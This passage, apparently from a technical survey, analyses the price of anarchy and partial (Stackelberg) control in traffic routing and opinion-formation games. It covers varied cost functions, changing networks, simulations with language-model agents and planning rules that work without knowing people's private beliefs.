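Self-driving cars are an obvious candidate for the directed share of traffic. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (Kolarich and Mehr, 2022) studies roads shared by self-driving and human-driven cars. Because self-driving cars can follow each other closely, each adds only a fraction μ of the delay that a human-driven car adds. If both kinds of car choose routes selfishly and delays are linear, an earlier bound shows that the price of anarchy is at most 4μ/(4μ − 1) when μ is above 1/4. This bound is 4/3 when μ = 1 and 2 when μ = 1/2, so the guarantee gets weaker as self-driving cars use the road more efficiently.

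Kolarich and Mehr adapt Scale by assigning each road enough self-driving cars to make up a share α of its total optimal traffic. If μ is 1/2 on every road and half the cars are self-driving, their inequalities give an upper limit of about 1.52. The drop from 2, which is also an upper limit, shows a better guarantee but does not prove a gain on every network. Traffic in this model is no longer interchangeable, because the self-driving cars the planner directs take up less room than other cars, and this makes the model slightly closer to the opinion game.

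Recommendations may sometimes replace direct control of drivers. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, simulate drivers who learn routes by trial and error on the Braess network. A recommender system that can predict how each driver will react chooses which signal to show them. The system steers the group to the social optimum, even when there are many drivers, and a larger set of possible signals can make it more effective. This works because the drivers are still learning. In routing games with very many drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic, recommendations cannot change the outcome if everyone responds rationally to them, just as telling people the optimal opinions changes nothing in the opinion game.

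All the guarantees for partial control assume that the planner wants a low social cost. *The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game* (Goldberg and Polpinit, 2007) replaces the planner with a firm that moves first and minimises the delay of its own traffic. In its example, the leader has 60 per cent of the traffic and a rival has the rest. One road takes x hours when it carries a fraction x of the total traffic, and the other always takes 1.2 hours. If both firms move at the same time, each sends 40 per cent of the total traffic along the first road, and the social cost is 0.88.

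If the larger firm moves first, it puts all its traffic on the x-road, and the rival reduces its traffic there to 30 per cent of the total. The leader's cost falls from 0.56 to 0.54, but the rival's rises from 0.32 to 0.39, and the social cost rises by 5.7 per cent to 0.93. Goldberg and Polpinit proved that with two firms, linear delays and any number of parallel roads, a selfish leader can raise the social cost by at most 32.2 per cent.

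## When agents or networks differ from the model

The results so far assume squared costs, opinions that are single numbers, a fixed network and free agents who always make their best response. When influence is mutual, other cost functions and opinions on several topics weaken the planner's guarantees only slightly. Networks that change are harder to handle because a controlled agent can lose the agents it influences. Calculations without a named author are again unpublished.

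### Other costs of disagreement

Suppose discomfort grows with the gap between two opinions raised to a power p, rather than squared. People still average the opinions they hear, but each opinion's weight is also multiplied by the gap to the power p − 2. With p = 1.5, an opinion 0.01 away counts ten times as much as one that is 1 away. Bhawalkar and colleagues therefore interpret a low p as a preference for like-minded people. They find that under mutual influence, the highest possible price of anarchy rises from 9/8 at p = 2 to about 1.65 at p = 1.06, and approaches 2 as p approaches 1.

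Holding any set of agents at their optimal statements keeps the loss within these limits, by the same argument as for squared costs. But the best commitment is harder to find because free agents no longer respond in proportion to a change in a controlled statement. Solving linear equations therefore no longer gives the best commitment.

At p = 1 the price of anarchy has no limit, because people then state the median of what they hear and believe instead of the mean. Bhawalkar and colleagues give the example of a group who all listen to one another and all believe 0. The optimum is for everybody to say 0, which has zero cost. But if everybody says 1, nobody gains by moving. Both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on where the group started. In a group of 100 with all weights equal to 1, a planner has to hold 50 people at 0 to be sure of moving everyone from 1 to 0. With only 49, each free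 person hears 49 people at 0 and 50 at 1, and their own belief makes this a tie, so they may stay at 1.

Steeper costs do not eliminate the inefficiency caused by one-way influence. In the star with 100 leaves, fourth-power costs lower the cost ratio only from 51 to about 37. Holding the centre at its optimal statement still achieves the optimum, because no agent listens to the leaves, whatever the cost function.

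If free agents have listeners and costs are fourth powers, the proof of the 1 + 1/ε bound requires much more total weight relative to influence. Each free agent's total weight must be at least 3(1 + ε)³ times its influence, and the bound becomes (1 + 1/ε)³. With ε = 1, total weight must be at least 24 times influence, and the bound is 8. For powers below 2 the proof fails, because the saving that offsets the damage can be arbitrarily small.

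### Opinions on several topics

People's views on taxes may depend on what they hear about public services. Banihashem and colleagues let each person hold a list of opinions and let disagreement on one topic affect the discomfort of disagreement on another. With squared costs, the discomfort of a gap x, now a list of numbers, is xᵀWx, where the matrix W determines how much each topic matters and how the topics interact.

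The single-topic bounds on the price of anarchy still hold when two people have opinions on different lists of topics, provided that their disagreement costs them both the same amount. The costs must also be convex, because without convexity the price of anarchy can be unbounded even for one topic.

The limits also hold when people form groups and each group chooses its members' statements to minimise their total cost, ignoring everyone else. Under mutual influence, the limit is the same as before. Under one-way influence, the effect of a group depends on who joins it. In the star, a group of 90 leaves changes nothing because the leaves influence nobody. If the centre forms a group with just ten leaves, the centre states 1/6 instead of 1, and the social cost falls from 50 to about 2.1.

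When agents speak on several topics, a planner may not need to fix everything an agent says. Suppose the centre of the star speaks on two topics, and each leaf cares only about the difference between the sum of the centre's two statements and the sum of its own. The planner then needs to fix only the centre's sum. The centre can split that sum between the topics as it likes, because the split doesn't affect the leaves.

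The same idea works for squared costs in general. The balance condition becomes an inequality between matrices, which an agent may violate for some combinations of topics but not others. Holding only the violating combinations at their optimal values is enough to guarantee the 1 + 1/ε bound.

### People who choose whom to listen to

On social media, people can stop following someone who no longer says what they like. Bhawalkar and colleagues model this with a nearest-neighbour game. Each person listens to the K people whose statements are closest to the person's own belief, with weight 1 on each, and puts weight ρK on that belief. If ρ is above 1, the price of anarchy is at most

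$$\frac{(\rho+6)(\rho+1)}{\rho(\rho-1)}$$

which is 12 for ρ = 2 and about 136 for ρ = 1.1. If ρ is at most 1, the price of anarchy is at least 1/ρ².

There is a limit for ρ above 1 because an outlier cannot keep many listeners. When beliefs lie on a line, each person is among the K nearest to at most 2K others. If the 100 leaves of the star could choose whom to listen to, with K = 1 and ρ = 1, they would listen to one another and say 0. Only the centre would have any discomfort, and the social cost would be 1/2 instead of 50.

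When people choose whom to listen to, they can also get stuck in an equilibrium with a much higher social cost than another. Suppose six people have beliefs 0, 0, 0.42, 0.58, 1 and 1, with K = 1 and ρ = 1/2. (This adapts an example that Bhawalkar and colleagues use for their lower bound.) In one equilibrium, the two people in the middle each listen to someone at the nearer end and say 0.14 and 0.86. They ignore each other, despite having similar beliefs, because each one's statement has moved too far from the other's belief. The social cost is 0.118. In another equilibrium they listen to each other and say about 0.48 and 0.52, and the social cost is only 0.006.

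A planner can move the group from the bad equilibrium to the good one by holding one middle person at 0.49. The other middle person is then much closer to that statement than to either end, so they link to the first middle person instead and say 0.52. Both stay in the good equilibrium after the planner's control ends. Temporary control can be enough when links change, but on a fixed network the other agents drift back to the old equilibrium once control ends.

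The planner's influence can vanish suddenly. If the planner makes the person who believes 0.42 say 0.17, the other middle person listens and says 0.31. If the planner lowers the statement to 0.15, the other person finds the people at 1 closer, stops listening and says 0.86. The social cost therefore jumps as the controlled statement changes, and the method for finding the best commitment no longer works.

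For ρ above 1, the planner can hold any set of agents at their own private beliefs, and the social cost will stay within the multiple of the optimum proved by Bhawalkar and colleagues. Their proof compares the equilibrium with the outcome where everyone states their own belief, and the extra terms in it vanish under this kind of control. The planner needs to know only the controlled agents' beliefs. This argument doesn't show that such control improves the outcome.

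The nearest-neighbour game may also have no equilibrium in which everyone makes a definite statement. With beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1, K = 1 and ρ = 1, the middle person can never settle on a neighbour. If they listen to the left-hand person, the three statements become 1/6, 1/3 and 2/3, and the right-hand person's statement is then closer to the middle person's belief of 1/2. If they listen to the right-hand person, the left-hand person's statement is closer, by symmetry. A planner can create an equilibrium by holding the right-hand person's statement at 2/3, after which the middle person settles at 7/12. Bhawalkar and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if the weights on other people change continuously with distance.

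The price of anarchy also depends on how people compromise. *Bounding the inefficiency of compromise in opinion formation* (Caragiannis, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2017) studies people who minimise their largest gap instead of the sum of squared gaps. In that nearest-neighbour game, the price of anarchy is exactly 3 for K = 1 and lies between K + 1 and 4(K + 1) for K of 3 or more. Even the best equilibrium can have a social cost at least (K + 1)/3 times the optimum, which is 7 times for K = 20. In such cases, moving the group from one equilibrium to another cannot remove the loss, so a planner has to keep controlling some agents.

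People don't always follow the closest voices. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics and Convergences for Markov Coevolutionary Opinion Formation Games*, let each person choose K neighbours at random in every round, favouring those whose statements are close to the person's belief. The chance of choosing a given set of neighbours is proportional to the product of e^(−βd) over its members, where d is the distance between a member's statement and the person's belief, and a larger β means a stronger preference for close statements. An audience then shrinks gradually as a statement moves away from its listeners' beliefs. With β = 10 in the six-person example, lowering the controlled statement from 0.17 to 0.15 reduces the other middle person's chance of listening from 31 to 27 per cent, whereas it would fall from certainty to zero if people always followed the closest voices.

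The convergence theorem applies to agents who learn by optimistic gradient ascent. In each round, an agent shifts its strategy in the direction that just increased its payoff, then steps further as if that direction will increase it again. After enough rounds, either the agents' strategies were close to an equilibrium in at least one round, or their average total payoff stayed above a certain share of the best possible.

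Reaching an approximate equilibrium is weaker than converging to one, because the agents may later leave it. The paper leaves open whether they eventually stay there. The approximation may also be rough, because its error includes a term proportional to ε divided by the learning rate, where ε is the chosen precision. The learning rate is at most of order 1/√T after T rounds, and T must be at least of order 1/ε², so this term does not shrink as ε does. The theorem also does not show how a planner could improve the outcome.

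### Agents that run on a language model

*Agent-based Modeling* reports simulations in which some agents do not use the averaging formula. Each run has 50 agents, and in every round each agent listens to the five others whose latest statements are closest to its belief. The beliefs come from Reddit comments about gun control and abortion, which a trained model scored from −1 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Agents give their own beliefs between 0.3 and 0.7 times the total weight they give their neighbours, so the upper bound that holds for ρ above 1 does not apply.

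Some agents average in the usual way. The others run on Phi-4, a language model with 14.7 billion parameters. Each of these has a persona, reads what its neighbours wrote, and writes its own opinion along with its reasoning and a short memory. The scoring model turns the written opinion into a number. The study has 540 runs, covering nine mixtures of the two kinds of agent, two topics and three kinds of starting network, with ten random seeds for each combination. The cost ratio is the cost of the outcome divided by the lowest possible cost on the network that the agents had formed by then.

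| Share of language-model agents | Cost ratio | Part from disagreement | Part from misstated beliefs | Polarisation (variance of statements) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 1/8 | 2.99 | 2.18 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 1/4 | 3.84 | 2.68 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| 1/2 | 5.25 | 3.61 | 1.64 | 0.47 |
| 3/4 | 5.86 | 3.88 | 1.98 | 0.40 |
| All | 5.56 | 3.14 | 2.42 | 0.30 |

With only averaging agents, the cost ratio is 1.14. It can slightly exceed 9/8, the limit when all influence is mutual, because about 15 per cent of the links run one way. Replacing six of the 50 agents with language-model agents raises the ratio to 2.99, which is 42 per cent of the total rise from 1.14 to 5.56. Once language-model agents make up about five eighths of the group, adding more makes no significant difference. The starting network has little effect, because the agents rebuild all their links after the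 first round.

The groups with the highest cost ratios are the least polarised. Language-model agents state more moderate opinions than they started with, but they still disagree with the agents they listen to. About half of the extra cost comes from agents moving away from their original beliefs. A planner who judged success by how much agents seem to agree would therefore prefer the groups with the highest cost ratios.

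Part of the gap may come from the study's design. The language model never receives an agent's numerical belief. It writes the agent's opening text from a keyword for one of five ranges, so beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7 lead to the same keyword, but the social cost measures the agent's distance from the exact number. The scoring model's scores have a correlation of 0.82 with human judgements on test texts, and its errors also add to the cost of language-model agents but not to that of averaging agents.

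The ratio also depends on the optimum. Because like-minded agents link up, the lowest possible cost may be small, and then even modest errors produce a high ratio. The study reports costs only as multiples of that optimum, so the table does not show how much total discomfort rose.

For a planner, the results are a warning that a few agents who depart from the averaging formula can raise the cost a great deal. They do not show whether control would help, because the study did not hold any agent at its optimal statement. The study also chose the language-model agents at random, so it does not test what happens when the most influential agents depart from the formula. The language-model agents all run on the same model with the same style of prompt, and the study does not compare them with people.

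### Mistakes that fade and mistakes that spread

An extension of the earlier proof bounds the harm that off-model agents can do on a fixed network. Suppose the planner holds every violating agent at its optimal statement. Let b_i be agent i's best response to what the others actually say, and let z_i be what it says instead. Then

$$C(z) \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)C(o) + 2\sum_{i \in U} T_i\,(z_i - o_i)(z_i - b_i)$$

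Agents who make their best response b_i add nothing to the last sum. Agents who err towards their optimal statement o_i, without overshooting it, lower the bound. The others raise it in proportion to their total weight and to their distances from both b_i and o_i.

In the star with 100 leaves and its centre at the optimal statement, the social cost is 0.98. If every leaf misses its best response by 0.1, each mistake adds 0.02, and together they triple the cost. A mistake of 0.1 by the centre alone adds 0.51, so the planner needs to be most precise about agents with large audiences.

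Mistakes have a bounded effect in the opinion game because private beliefs keep pulling agents' statements back. If each free agent misses its best response by up to δ in every round, the statements end up within δ/(1 − q) of the equilibrium, where q is the largest share of weight that a free agent puts on other free agents. On the line of three without control, this bound is 3δ.

When agents have no private beliefs, small mistakes can spread through a whole network. Bai and Sun (2026), in *The price of uncertainty for social consensus*, study agents who can choose only red or blue and switch to whichever colour they think most of their neighbours have. Agents may miscount by a factor of up to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, an agent with 100 red neighbours and 109 blue ones may count 110 red and turn red, which increases the number of pairs of neighbours who disagree.

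Bai and Sun prove that such mistakes can multiply the social cost by a factor of order ε²n², where n is the number of agents and ε is not too small. They build a network in layers, where each switch gives the next layer enough red neighbours to make the same mistake. They compare the final cost with the cost of the starting state instead of the optimum, and assume that an adversary chooses both the mistakes and the order in which agents move.

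In their construction, a planner can prevent the cascade by controlling one agent. The second layer has only one agent, and everyone beyond the first layer starts blue. If the planner holds that agent at blue, nobody beyond the second layer ever has a red neighbour.

### Planning without knowing what people believe

The planner can choose whom to control from the weights alone, but the optimal statements depend on beliefs that people may keep to themselves. In the work of Tu and colleagues, an attacker who sees only the network treats everyone as believing 0 and looks for the k people who would cause the most disagreement if they believed 1 instead. Finding the best k people is NP-hard, but an efficient method comes within a constant factor of the optimum when k is a fixed share of the network. A planner could use the same method to decide whom to protect from such an attack, but not to decide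 what those people should say.

A planner can avoid that question by giving controlled agents a rule instead of a fixed statement. Each one averages in the people who listen to it, as in the formula for the social optimum, but uses what they are actually saying:

$$z_i = \frac{w_{ii}s_i + \sum_{j \neq i}(w_{ij}+w_{ji})\,z_j}{w_{ii} + \sum_{j \neq i}(w_{ij}+w_{ji})}$$

The agent needs to know its own belief, the weights and what its listeners say. A newsreader could learn what listeners say from a survey. Nobody has to reveal a private belief. If every agent with listeners follows this rule, the group reaches the social optimum, because the best response of an agent without listeners is already optimal. In the star, the centre hears the leaves, moves towards them as they move towards it, and settles at its optimal statement, 2/(n + 1).

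If only some agents follow the rule, the bound of 1 + 1/ε requires every free agent to satisfy the balance condition without counting the weight it puts on controlled agents. The condition is stricter because a controlled agent may no longer be at its optimal statement, so listening to it does not necessarily pull a free agent towards the optimum.

The rule avoids the harm that optimum commitment caused in the example with two leaders and thirty shared followers. If the planner controls only M, the rule has M say 1/2, and if the planner controls only L, it has L say 0.286. Each is the best commitment in its case, even though the planner doesn't know anyone's belief.

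The rule does less well when influence passes through many layers. In the tree with eight listeners per agent and five layers below the root, where only the root believes 1, a planner who applies the rule to the root alone reduces the social cost from 124 to 5.6, which is 6.4 times the optimum. The root hears its eight listeners express opinions half as large as its own, and it settles at 0.2. It takes these listeners into account but not the discomfort of the thousands of agents further down. A planner who knew all the beliefs could reach 3.0 times the optimum with optimum commitment, or 1.13 times with the best commitment.
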